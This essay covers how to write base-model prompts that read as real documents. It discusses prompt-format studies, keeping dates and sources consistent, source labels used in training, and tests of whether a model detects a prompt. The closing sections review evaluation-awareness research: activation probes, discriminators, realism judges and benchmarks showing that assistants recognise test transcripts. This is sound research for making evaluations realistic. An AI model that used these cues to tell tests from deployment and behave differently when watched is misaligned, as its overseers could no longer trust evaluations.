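### What the experiments measured

The best-known figures for this approach come from Reynolds and McDonell, who compared prompts for translating a standard set of French sentences with two of the smaller GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures the overlap of short word sequences with a human translation. Higher scores are better. A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples, and a ten-shot prompt contains ten. One format was OpenAI's own, another gave only the names of the two languages, each with a colon, and the third was a line of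 narrative in which a "masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase".

| Prompt format | Solved examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Language names and colons | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Language names and colons | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Language names and colons | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
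| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the colon prompt with no examples beat OpenAI's format with ten, and adding ten examples to the colon prompt made almost no difference. Reynolds and McDonell conclude that examples mainly indicate which task the model should do, since ten sentences are too few to teach it French. A single example made the colon prompt worse on both models. Reading the outputs, they found that the model treated the example as part of a continuing story, so the example's content leaked into the translation.

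The evidence for a general advantage is limited. On Babbage, OpenAI's ten-shot prompt did slightly better than the colon prompt with no examples. OpenAI had reported scores of 36.4 and 38.3 with 64 examples, higher than any in the table, but Reynolds and McDonell could not rerun that test because of limits on the service. They tested only one task on two models, and they inferred which of OpenAI's published model sizes those two matched.

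The table also doesn't show that a natural document works better than an artificial one. A pair of lines marked "French:" and "English:" could come from a phrasebook, but could just as well come from a prompt. The sentence about the masterful translator resembles no common document, and it did about as well. Both of these successful formats make an English sentence the obvious next thing. In many of the failures with OpenAI's zero-shot prompt, the model wrote more French, or a row of blanks as if for a student to fill in, instead of a translation. A worksheet is a good guess for a page that gives a French sentence and an instruction to translate it, so at least some of the low score came from the model inferring the wrong source.

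The list-sorting example, in which GPT-3 did better when the prompt looked like a Python tutorial, has held up less well. In a later test on lists of ten numbers, the base model davinci-002 sorted about 60% correctly with either the tutorial framing or a plain request. Using 32 solved examples with no framing lowered this to about 25%. A trial with the base version of Mixtral 8x7B, a more capable open model, found no meaningful difference between the three kinds of prompt. Perhaps stronger models can identify a simple task from almost any description. If so, the choice of document would matter less for whether a model can do a task and more for whose voice it uses.

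Naming a source is another way to choose a document, and it has been tested on a larger set of models. *According to* (Weller, Marone and colleagues, 2023) added phrases such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to factual questions and measured what share of the 25-character sequences in each answer also occurs in Wikipedia. Wikipedia pages themselves score 99.9%, and a random sample from a general training corpus scores about 17%. The best phrase raised the overlap by 5% to 105%, depending on the model and the set of questions. Phrases that told the model to avoid Wikipedia or use a different source left the overlap the same or lowered it, so the effect comes from the meaning of the phrase and not merely from the extra words.

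For ChatGPT, the gains were small. On a set of questions that people had typed into Google, "Answer according to Wikipedia" raised the overlap from 32.8% to 34.3% and the share of correct answers from 32.9% to 34.8%. Two other phrases sounded more like the start of a reply. One had an expert Wikipedia editor declare confidence in the answer, and the other announced a direct quotation. Both raised the overlap slightly on these questions, but accuracy fell to 30.2% with the first and 27.6% with the second.

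Weller and colleagues tested mostly post-trained models, and their phrases are instructions attached to questions, which are strong cues that the model is being queried. A base model needs the source to be indicated without an instruction. For example, someone who wants encyclopedia content can write an entry's title and the first half of its opening sentence, which suggests that the text comes from an encyclopedia.

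We can't tell from these results which document will work best on a new model. EleutherAI, a research group that trains open language models, compared a range of prompts on three small GPT-3 models and two of its own. The group was surprised to find almost no correlation between how well a prompt did on one model and how well it did on another, since the models had learned from similar data. Sclar and colleagues found something similar for formatting, so a collection of successful prompts from 2021 is more useful for its ideas than for its wording.

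### When the document only claims to contain the answer

A model can recognise a prompt as the right kind of document and still produce no better output. Hubinger and colleagues gave text-davinci-003, a post-trained model of the GPT-3.5 generation, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" and had it continue with the most probable token at each step. It replied that there is unfortunately no single solution, then gave some general advice about defining goals. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, an organisation that works on the problem, the model wrote an introduction announcing that the report presented a full solution, with a set of principles and strategies.

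Both continuations are sensible predictions. An article with the first title probably explains why the problem is hard, whereas a research organisation would be less likely to put the second title on a report that offered no solution. The added words changed the model's prediction of what the document would contain. But Hubinger and colleagues could not tell whether the output was the model's best attempt at a solution or only a prediction of what might appear as a solution in such a report. A report with that title could be confident and mistaken. The model's later training makes the result even harder to interpret.

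They say that each sample was their first try, so they did not pick the example from many. They had earlier used a similar example with a future date in the title, but removed it when further tests left them unsure the effect was real. A single pair of outputs is weak evidence in any case. Problems with known answers would be a better test, because one could check whether a more authoritative title produces more correct solutions or just more confident ones.

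The model may also take the document for fiction or parody, especially if its title is grand. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could be the heading of either a serious attempt to extract information from a model or an April Fools' Day post. A prompt writer who wants the best possible answer may be inclined to call the document definitive, complete or the work of the world's leading authority. Such claims are common in humor and advertising but rare in serious authors' descriptions of their own work.

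Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding observations that a joke would not produce. The prompt could show the textbook still online on several days other than April 1, along with technical reviews and newspaper reports about it. It could even include cryptographically signed statements from researchers that the solution is valid. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to be enough in the long run and consider the problem minor. However, the writer has to invent each addition convincingly, and any contradiction may make the text look more like fiction than before.

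Fictional prompts can be useful, but the model then has to continue the story plausibly, which may not require answering the question. Reynolds and McDonell wrote a prompt in which a narrator types a question into an "Expert Generator", a machine that finds the person best qualified to answer and simulates them. When the question was how to make sure that advanced AI is aligned, the machine chose Elon Musk, which surprised the narrator, who had expected a philosopher or a computer scientist. When the question was why the sky is blue, it chose Carl Sagan, who correctly explained how air scatters light. When the question was a short algebra problem, it chose John von Neumann, who stared at the narrator in silence however often the question was repeated.

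The opposite mistake is to choose a believable author who is not good enough. Early GPT-3 users learned to remove typos from their prompts, because a careless writer is likely to stay careless. Similarly, a story that opens unimaginatively tends to continue that way. An author can also be skilled but wrong for the subject. When one user had text-davinci-002 explain sorting algorithms in the style of Chaucer, the imitation was convincing, but the explanations became less accurate.

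### One prompt in four drafts

Suppose the owner of an old stone cottage wants to know why it has become damp. The first draft of the prompt is just the question: "Why did my house get damp after a builder repointed the front wall?" (Repointing means replacing the mortar between the stones.) This text could come from a search box, a list of common questions on a builder's website, a forum or a chatbot log. A chatbot log is a likely source because the question is complete, polite and addressed to nobody. The text also gives no reason to expect a careful answer.

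The second draft turns the question into a thread on a home-repair forum, titled "Damp after repointing". In the opening post, someone who bought the cottage in the spring complains that the plaster is wet and that her builder blames condensation. The prompt ends with the name and date above the first reply. The thread shows who is asking and why she is annoyed, so the request no longer appears without context. The new risk is that the reply will have a less reliable author. It may come from a surveyor, but it may equally come from another owner with the same problem or someone joking about buying old houses.

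To get a better author, the third draft replaces the forum with a title page, "The Definitive Guide to Damp Walls, by Britain's Greatest Living Expert on Old Buildings", followed by a first chapter on repointing. This removes the amateur and the question, but the superlatives, which were meant to raise the quality of the answer, mostly change the genre. The title now suggests a comic column, or a brochure from a firm that sells damp treatments. If the model infers the brochure, the continuation will recommend a treatment whatever the cause of the damp.

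The fourth draft shows the author's competence through the work instead of praising it:

> 4 MILL ROW: DAMP IN THE FRONT WALL
>
> Report for Mrs J. Anstey after a visit on 12 November 2009, by an independent surveyor
>
> 1. Construction. The house dates from about 1860. The outer walls are of local sandstone, some 500 mm thick, laid in lime mortar.
>
> 2. Recent work. In June a contractor repointed the whole of the front wall in cement. The rear wall still has its original mortar.
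>
> 3. Observations. The plaster on the front wall is damp in patches up to 1.8 m above the floor. The plaster on the rear wall is dry. The gutters and downpipes are sound.
>
> 4. Discussion

Mrs Anstey has commissioned the report, so its purpose is clear without anyone asking a question, and a discussion of the cause has to come next because reports of this kind contain one. The word "independent" makes it less likely that the report was written by a firm with something to sell. The numbered headings organise the surveyor's findings rather than specify what the model should write. The prompt stops before the verdict, which leaves room to compare the two walls first. A competent surveyor would probably notice that only the wall with cement joints is wet, and explain that cement holds in moisture that lime mortar would let out.

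Surveyors worry about liability, so the discussion in this draft may hedge every statement and end by recommending a specialist. In that case, a different document may work better, such as a conservation society's case study written after the owner had the cement removed and the wall dried out. The observations also have to be the owner's own. If she makes up the dry rear wall because it sounds right, the model will diagnose an invented house. The date, the kind of stone and the order of events in the report also have to be consistent with each other.

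## Making dates, facts and sources agree

The surveyor's report on 4 Mill Row is dated 12 November 2009, so everything else in it has to be possible on that day. Suppose it mentions that the surveyor photographed the wall with an iPhone 12, which Apple released in 2020. A real report could contain this mistake if somebody mistyped the year or edited the file later. A careless novelist or someone who invented the date for a prompt could also have made it.

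If the mistake occurs in one real report in 10,000 and in one prompt in 50, its likelihood ratio is 200. That turns odds of 1 to 99 in favour of a machine context into about 2 to 1. These rates are invented, but genuine documents rarely contain impossible details. An error can therefore be strong evidence of a prompt even if it is uncommon in prompts.

A mistake near the end also affects how a predictor treats everything before it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was very probably there yesterday. Similarly, if the last paragraph mentions a phone too modern for the date in the heading, that date becomes less credible, even if the heading was convincing on its own.

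### Dates later than the training data

The phone is an anachronism, a detail that doesn't fit the date of the text around it. A different problem arises when the whole document is dated after the model's training data was collected. Text in the training data with such dates is mostly forecasts, science fiction and misprints, so the model may treat an accurate report from last week as one of these.

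Hubinger and colleagues looked for this effect in text-davinci-002 by asking it whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. The model often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, even when nothing obvious in the text tied them to a year. But the effect was inconsistent, and the model could reject an article dated 2050 but accept it when dated 2100. It also accepted a story about the Democrats' success in midterm elections when the date was in an odd-numbered year, which has no midterms, and a story about snowy weather in New York dated July.

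If GPT-3.5 rejected articles because newspapers from the future are impossible, it should have rejected 2100 as firmly as 2050, and if it compared the facts with the date, it should have flagged the snow. It may therefore have rejected years after 2022 only because they are unfamiliar at the top of a news story. Hubinger and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and weakly believe that GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction. They give no counts, and the model had been through instruction training. Its answer to a direct question about authenticity may also differ from how it would have continued the article.

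### How models estimate a date

Long before large language models existed, software could estimate when a text was written. *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of research on questions about time, describes a method from 2005 that compared a document's words with word frequencies in different periods. Another, from 2006, used words whose frequency rises and falls periodically. Ordinary vocabulary can therefore reveal a prompt's real date, even if the writer has removed every mention of inventions too recent for its supposed date.

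Base models also have a fairly precise boundary between past and future, at least in their grammar. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 base models openings such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The first year for which the past tense was less likely than the present or future was, on average, 0.85 years from the end of the model's training data. Two other tests, which relied on facts instead of verb tense, did not identify the year clearly.

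The same models are much less certain when they have to name the current year. With openings such as "Story: The year is", the base version of OLMo2-7B answered 2016 on average, although its training data ran to the end of 2023. Its most likely answer had a probability of only about 6%, and different wordings led to different years. A prompt without a date therefore leaves a wide range of possible periods for a base model, so the writer has to indicate the period if it matters.

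Indicating the date may not be enough to make the model write consistently from that date. When van Adrichem and colleagues put a target year in the prompt, the year the model stated matched the target in up to 94.6% of cases, but the year at which its verbs changed tense matched in only 1.7%. If a letter dated 1974 contains the words "In 1980 there", the model may well continue with "was", as if 1980 were in the past. The experiment set the year with an instruction, so a full page of 1974 correspondence might have more effect. Still, a writer should check the tenses in the output before concluding that the model is writing from the intended date.

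*Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026) found a similar problem with how models use stated dates. The study gave six models from different developers German and Latin quotations from five centuries of weather records and had them estimate how warm the weather had been. All six estimated too cold before 1800 and too warm afterwards, which the paper attributes to their failure to adjust for the date given with each quotation.

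In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models write from within a historical period. Each of their 866 questions specifies a source dated between 1831 and 1930, such as an American encyclopedia published in 1897, and nearly all the reference answers come from texts of the time. They trained one classifier to distinguish real historical prose from machine-written imitations, and another to estimate the date of publication. None of the models was fully persuasive, but reasoning models could usually reject their own poor answers when these appeared as options in a multiple-choice question.

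This suggests that a model may recognise a weak imitation of 1870s prose even if it can't write a better one. The evidence is indirect, since choosing between answers is a different task from continuing a text. The test also shows that a prompt has to describe its source much more specifically than "Victorian", a label that Underwood and colleagues say mostly produces stilted references to propriety. They asked, for instance, how central Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. In 1922, the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu credited Indians who had founded a college long before Macaulay's minute on education. An 1882 colonial government report said Macaulay's advocacy had decided the matter. A prompt that names one of these sources but makes the other's argument is inconsistent, even if all its dates are right.

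Someone who needs an old document can also use a model trained only on old text. When filling in a missing phrase or sentence, Talkie 1930, a 13-billion-parameter base model, selected the period answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for a web-trained model of the same size. Because its training text predates chatbots, it should also contain hardly any machine contexts. But Underwood and colleagues found that such models could not compete with commercial ones at writing free-form answers.

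### Present, future or past

The writer has to choose a date before making the details fit it. For a base model, a document from the present is one from shortly before its training data ends. The model has a lot of material from that time, but recent text is more likely to come from an AI system. A date before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, makes a machine author less likely and has no drawback if the subject hasn't changed since.

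A present-day document also limits what the writer can ask for, because the model may infer that a deceptive AI was responsible for any achievement that isn't yet plausible. Hubinger and colleagues mention the milder possibility that the model infers a world where research in general is further along. They also consider removing whatever makes the achievement seem implausible from the training data, but this requires control over training, and the model might learn to predict the filter.

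Hubinger and colleagues doubt that a future date gets around the limit with current models, even though it would give the achievement time to happen. Their best guess is that a model mostly predicts what someone today would write while claiming to be in the future. GPT-3.5, for example, tended to use "today" for the actual present even when the prompt told it otherwise. A more capable model might do better, because its training text comes from many different years and developers often train a finished model further on newer text, which makes a document from next year reasonable to expect.

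Developers could encourage real forecasts by training on documents in date order, so that the model always has to predict text from later than anything it has seen. Hubinger and colleagues note that unless the data has large gaps, this only trains the model to predict a very short time ahead, and that large gaps leave few training examples. They are undecided about whether a present or future date is better. For someone using a finished base model, a future date mostly adds the risk of getting fiction.

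The other option is to invent a plausible document from the past, such as a 1995 engineering report. The date makes a machine author unlikely, since few machines wrote engineering reports then. But the model has also learned what happened later, and some of that may leak into the text, as the results on verb tense suggest. The prompt can also contradict the historical record. If a famous minister resigns in a year when he actually stayed in office, the most likely source is an alternative-history novel. Obscure people and small events are safer because they leave few records for the model to learn from, so a parish newsletter is easier to invent than the minutes of a cabinet meeting.

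### Content that does not belong

A document with consistent dates can still contain a passage that doesn't belong. Developers hide an unrelated passage in a long input to test whether a model can find it, which they call a needle-in-a-haystack test. In *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans gives the example of a pizza recipe inside a text by Shakespeare. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in 2024, a widely shared Twitter post showed the model remarking that an out-of-place sentence looked like a test.

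Evans considers such posts impressive but isolated, since one example can't show whether a model notices this sort of thing regularly or got lucky once. His group created the Situational Awareness Dataset to provide firmer evidence, and put about 12,000 questions to 19 models. When asked to describe its situation at length, Claude 3 Opus guessed that it might be part of a study of self-awareness in language models. It did so often enough that he doesn't attribute it to chance, although those questions resemble a study much more than a recipe does.

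Claude 3 Opus is an assistant, so it can comment on a strange passage. A base model would be more likely to reveal its inference through what it writes next, for instance by following the Shakespeare with a quiz question about the recipe. Not every interruption suggests a test, because models are trained on many web pages that break up their stories with advertisements and links. A plain statement about pizza in the middle of a speech from *Hamlet* lacks the ordinary explanation that a pizza advertisement between two acts would have.

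Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar problem with video. If a clip subtly violates the laws of physics, the model may infer that it comes from an animated film and continue it as animation. A second AI could generate more accurate material, but the first model might recognise this and start predicting the second AI's output. They suggest conditioning on a judgement instead, such as another model's verdict that a picture contains a dog, which removes the need to produce a convincing picture. The nearest equivalent in a text prompt is to leave out a detail that the writer would otherwise have to guess.

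### Source headers

The words "New York Times" at the top of a page are weak evidence of its source. A web address would be much stronger evidence if the model had seen one attached to every document in its training. Software records the address when it collects a page, so a blogger can copy a newspaper's heading but not its address.

This works only if the developer keeps the pages' addresses in the training data. Training software often reduces pages to plain text, and then an address at the top of a prompt is just another string that somebody could have pasted there.

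Hubinger and colleagues propose adding marked fields to the training text that give each document's address and date. The version they think is probably best, which they credit to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, inserts the fields at random points, with the address and date in random order. If a field always came first, the model would mainly learn to use it. When the field comes later, the model also has to work out the source from the text before it, so someone could open a field after a passage and read the model's guess about the source.

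They also want developers to commit to never putting false fields in the training data, and to make this as obvious to the model as possible. The rarer false fields are in training, the stronger the evidence a field provides. Suppose one training document in 1,000 has a false address, and a prompt combines a newspaper's address with text that is 10,000 times more likely to appear under a false address than under a true one. The probability that the address is true is then about 9% (odds of 999 to 10,000). If only one document in a million had a false address, the odds would be about 100 to 1 that the address is true.

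Hubinger and colleagues think false fields in a prompt should do no harm, provided that the model has learned to predict only what its training data would contain. If it has learned to predict any similar-looking text, then prompts with false fields are part of what it predicts, and it may treat the fields as unreliable.

### Experiments with source labels in training

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on text that began with a label for its source. For one large collection of web pages, each page's address followed the label. They then prompted the model with invented addresses for a CNN story about a US president meeting a British prime minister, changing only the year. The model wrote about George W. Bush and Tony Blair for 2007, Barack Obama and David Cameron for 2014, and Donald Trump and Theresa May for 2018.

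The date in the address led the model to write about the right period, but some details were wrong. Each address was dated 20 September, and the 2007 story still had Blair as prime minister, although Gordon Brown had replaced him by then. The 2018 story announced a first meeting between Trump and May, who had already met in January 2017. Keskar and colleagues published single samples and did not count how often the method worked. Other samples show that the site matters as well as the date. When the address contained "star-spotted", the model wrote about astronomy if the site was CNN and about an actress in New York if it was an entertainment site.

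They also reversed the calculation, ranking sources by how probable each made a given sentence. The top-ranked source for "Global warming is a lie" was a forum for simple explanations, but adding a full stop to the sentence moved a forum for unpopular opinions to the top.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, compared two 1.6-billion-parameter models trained on the same amount of text. For the first 90% of one model's training, each page's domain name came before its text. The rest of that model's training, and all of the other's, used plain text. The researchers then tested both models on ten sets of questions, with and without an invented web address that suited the task, such as one for a fact-quiz site.

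| Training | Average score with no address in the prompt | Average score with an invented address |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text only | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Domain names, then plain text | 56.7 | 57.2 |

The address made almost no difference to the model trained on plain text. The model trained with domain names gained a little, but some of that gain could be chance, because each model was trained only once and each test had 1,000 questions. The choice of site had a larger effect on some individual tests. On common-sense questions without worked examples, the model trained with domain names scored 53.6 with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content, and 60.9 with the address of a trivia site.

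An address can still have some effect on an ordinary model. When Gao and colleagues generated text with only a Wikipedia address as the prompt, the output of both models became less toxic, though the model trained with domain names improved more. Leaving the address out can also lower the performance of a model trained with domain names throughout, which averaged only 50.3 without them. The method therefore ends with a period of training on plain text.

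Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, looked at which parts of a web address help during training. The domain usually indicates a page's type and quality, and the rest usually indicates its topic. Using both worked better than either alone. A writer who includes a full address should therefore make sure that the part after the domain matches the text. Fan and colleagues also trained a model with a two-digit quality score after each document, and it learned to predict the scores very accurately. This supports the idea that placing fields later in a text would teach a model to infer their contents.

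Training a model with source labels can make it worse at inferring the hidden characteristics of a text from a short prompt. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found this using artificial grammars, where the researchers control exactly what kind of source produced each text. The models trained with labels caught up when the prompt was longer. If natural language works the same way, a short prompt without a header is a poor choice for a model trained with labels.

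More recent work applies the idea to news and to larger models. *MAPLE* (2026) found that keeping source information during training on news text worked modestly but consistently better than supplying it only in the prompt. It suggests doing the same with publication dates, so that a model could correctly answer "Who is the president?" for different years. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model whose developers put a readable line before each training example, giving its content type, language, subject area and source.

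For a model like this, the best header uses the developer's own format, if that format is public. A title and byline like those on real pages are better for a model trained on plain text, because the developer's header would be an unfamiliar block of labels and might suggest a data file or a prompt.

### A checklist applied to one document

The following prompt is supposed to pass for a newspaper story about a bridge in an English village. It has eight faults.

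> THE NEW YORK TIMES
>
> Tuesday 14 March 1983
>
> LENE BRIDGE TO CLOSE FOR REPAIRS
>
> The 80-year-old toll bridge at Eastmere, which opened in 1911, will close on Monday in what would become the longest closure in the county's history. Limestone is a sedimentary rock made mostly of calcium carbonate. The toll will stay at 1s. 6d., the council said on its website.
>
> Work on the approach roads will take longer. In 1985 there

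| Check | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Would this source have published this text? | An American newspaper would hardly cover repairs to a village bridge | Name a local weekly |
| Do weekdays, seasons and elections fit the calendar? | 14 March 1983 was a Monday | Use Friday 11 March |
| Do ages, totals and intervals add up? | A bridge that opened in 1911 was not 80 years old | Leave out the age |
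| Is anything too recent for the date? | The council could not have had a website | Quote a spokesman |
| Is anything too old for the date? | Britain had stopped using shillings in 1971 | Give the toll as 10p |
| Could the author have known this at the time? | "What would become" is hindsight | Give the expected length of the closure |
| Does each sentence have a reason to be there? | The definition of limestone tells a local reader nothing useful | Say what has happened to the limestone |
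| Does the last line fit the date? | "In 1985 there" invites "was" | Add "will be" |

Some repairs affect others. A local weekly would probably not come out on a Monday, so correcting only the weekday would have left a new problem. A model like text-davinci-002 might not have noticed the wrong weekday at all, but checking a calendar takes less time than finding out. The repaired version reads:

> EASTMERE GAZETTE
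>
> Friday 11 March 1983
>
> LENE BRIDGE TO CLOSE FOR REPAIRS
>
> The toll bridge at Eastmere, which opened in 1911, will close on Monday for about nine weeks. Frost has split the limestone in two of the piers. The toll will stay at 10p, a council spokesman said.
>
> Work on the approach roads will take longer. In 1985 there will be

The checklist doesn't cover wording that was possible in 1983 but unusual. In earlier work, Underwood and colleagues found that people could tell real historical passages from machine-written imitations when they saw them side by side, but could not necessarily rate a passage on its own. It therefore helps to compare the draft with a few real stories about road and bridge closures from local papers of the early 1980s and look for what makes it stand out.

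## Testing whether the model has noticed, and whether stronger models notice more

Comparing the bridge story with real newspaper cuttings shows whether it would convince a person. The model may react to features no reader would spot, so the writer also has to test the story on the model that will continue it. Some tests need only the model's output. Others need the probabilities it assigns, a collection of comparison texts, or its internal activations. The tests become more demanding in roughly that order.

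### Counting hits in the output

The easiest test is to generate many continuations of a prompt and count the hits, which are those that mention AI, prompts or tests, or that turn into instructions, a quiz or a chatbot's reply. One sentence about language models in a 1983 story about a toll bridge would be nearly conclusive evidence that the model has noticed, but it would mean nothing in an article on the future of AI. The writer therefore needs a control, such as real documents of the same kind, cut off at a similar point and continued by the same model. These will produce some hits too, because web pages run on into comments and unrelated posts.

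A small sample can't establish that hits are rare. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no hits in n independent continuations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence, roughly 3/n.

| Continuations, none of them a hit | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Comparing two drafts takes more continuations. A writer needs about 1,100 from each draft to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 2% rate and a 4% rate. Recording where each hit occurs also helps, because an early hit is better evidence about the prompt than a late one, which may be a reaction to the model's own text.

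A bigger weakness is that a model can put a lot of weight on a machine context without showing it. If w is that weight and r is the chance that a continuation written in a machine context contains a hit, the rate of hits is w × r. If r is 5%, finding no hits in 100 continuations still leaves w as high as 59%. The writer can estimate r by giving the model an undisguised query and counting hits the same way. If that query also produces few hits, the test is too weak to show that the model hasn't noticed a disguised one.

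### Letting the document name its author

The writer can end a copy of the prompt at the point where the document would name its source, instead of waiting for a hit. The bridge story could end with "Report by", and a letter could end just before the signature. It has to be a copy because the added words would also affect the continuation the writer wants.

This test detects a machine author better than it detects a prompt. Someone who writes a prompt for a 1983 news story expects a reporter's name after "Report by", so a model that has recognised the prompt will also predict one. The writer can avoid this problem by asking from outside the document, for example by placing the story in a teacher's handout that continues "The passage above comes from". But the handout adds its own cues, because exercises about where a text came from are now often about AI.

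A writer with access to the model's probabilities doesn't need to sample. They can directly measure the probability the model assigns to a human byline and to a machine byline, even when one of them is one in a million.

The 2023 example with text-davinci-002 shows why the probabilities matter. The model ended its own article on the future of AI with a byline for "an AI writer", but named Sophia as the author when the byline came directly under the heading. Hubinger and colleagues thought the first result seemed to imply that, by the end of the article, the model gave most of its probability to a machine author. That doesn't necessarily follow, because they always took the most probable token, and the probability of a human author is split among thousands of names. Suppose the model gives 6% to "an", 4% to the most common first name and 70% to all first names together. It will write "an",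 and probably then "AI writer", although a named person is far more likely. The name Sophia is also ambiguous, because it belongs to a talking robot that the press has covered widely since 2016 and that could easily appear in an article about the future of AI.

The position of the byline also complicates this. The next table gives invented odds of a machine byline versus a human one for two articles under the same heading.

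| Article | Byline directly under the heading | Byline after the text |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a journalist | 1 to 200 | 1 to 20 |
| Written by the model | 1 to 200 | 1 to 10 |

The odds under the heading are the same because the model hasn't read either article yet. By the bottom row, the odds of a machine author have risen twentyfold for the model's article, but also tenfold for the journalist's, which no machine wrote. Asking the question by ending the page with "This article was written by" creates a cue, because news stories usually name their author at the top and the sentence resembles the notice that some publishers put under automated stories. Compared with the journalist's article, which has the byline in the same place, the text of the model's article only doubles the odds.

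Hubinger and colleagues mention this explanation but report no such control. A writer can run one with a few real articles. The control also accounts for the fact that "an AI writer" and "a staff reporter" are not equally common phrases in any context. The test fits most naturally in documents that name their author at the end, such as letters and surveyors' reports.

### Training a discriminator

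Hubinger and colleagues suggest training a second model, called a discriminator, to tell real text from prompts, and then using only the prompts it classifies as real. The real texts and prompts in the training data should match in subject, length and period. Otherwise the discriminator may learn to identify prompts by those differences, such as their shorter length or narrower range of subjects.

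The method works only if the discriminator is as good at spotting prompts as the model that will receive them. A large base model may still recognize a prompt that gets past a small classifier, so it makes sense to build the discriminator from the same base model. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest leaving out anything that nobody could fake, which forces the model to account for all the forms the missing part might have taken. They warn that the omission may itself be a cue. An example would be an email with all its technical headers except the cryptographic signature that mail servers add.

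Revising a draft until the discriminator accepts it also risks fitting the draft to the discriminator's blind spots. A second discriminator, trained on different examples and used only once at the end, gives some protection.

Using an existing assistant as the judge takes fewer resources. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), the judge compares a record of a simulated coding session with a record of a real one and tries to pick out the simulated one. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge mistakes the simulated session for the real one. A rate of 50% means the judge can't tell them apart.

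Kissane and colleagues compared records in pairs because ratings of single records were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real sessions as tests, and its ratings clustered around a few values. A comparison cancels out a judge's general suspicion if the real records are similar in kind to the simulated ones.

A writer could pair the bridge story with real stories from local papers of the period in the same way. But 25 comparisons are too few for a precise result, since even a perfect imitation could score anywhere from 30% to 70% by chance.

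### Reading the activations

The most expensive test needs the model's weights, which anyone who runs a downloaded base model already has. A probe is a simple calculation on a model's activations that estimates whether some property is present. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built theirs from 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair said that the model was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. Subtracting the average activations for the second kind from the average for the first gives a direction v, which they scaled to length one. The score of a new prompt x is then

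s(x) = a(x) · v,

where a(x) is the activation at the prompt's last token. A high score means that the prompt resembles ordinary use, and a low score means that it resembles a test. The researchers computed a separate direction and score for each layer of the network.

AUROC, the measure of accuracy here, is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen test prompt and a randomly chosen ordinary prompt correctly. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The probe scored above 0.7 at separating ordinary chat prompts from items in an honesty test, using the best layer of each of six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In some layers the score fell below 0.5, so choosing the layer after seeing the results makes the probe look better than it would be in practice.

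A good score doesn't prove that the model recognises tests, because chat messages and test items also differ in topic, length and tone. A direction that tracked formality could separate them too. Heidari and colleagues showed that random directions separated them less well, but this doesn't rule out formality. Better evidence comes from adding the direction to the activations while the model writes. In the four models where they tried this, the output referred to being evaluated more often, with scores rising by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

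However, the probe barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention being evaluated. The rank correlation between the probe's score and how often the model mentioned it stayed below 0.19 in all six models, and in four of them it was no higher than for a random direction. A prompt can therefore score high on one measure and low on the other, and neither measure is clearly the correct one. Testing a disguised prompt also requires a new probe, built from real documents and matching imitations, because this one distinguishes between two kinds of query to a model.

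### How well assistants recognise tests

Most of the evidence on recognition is about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that an input is a test and not ordinary use, and it comes almost entirely from assistants. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025), an early benchmark, had 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the nine models covered by the earlier benchmark reached an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 on tasks where the model acts with tools over many steps.

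Li and colleagues tested 12 newer models on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use. After reading a transcript, a model answered up to five questions about whether the transcript came from a test. The researchers chose these questions separately for each model from a pool of 20, because wording that worked well for one model could do little better than chance for another. Each transcript's score was the share of the model's answers that pointed to a test.

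All 12 models did much better than chance, scoring from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. At each of three companies, the newest model scored highest, with scores rising from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google. Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. The Anthropic comparison does not separate age from size, because Haiku is the company's small model and Opus is much larger.

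Asking a model about tests may make it more suspicious. AUROC depends only on how the transcripts are ranked, so it doesn't change if suspicion rises equally for all of them, but it can be misleading if the question raises suspicion mainly about ambiguous ones. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, reasoning that a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted.

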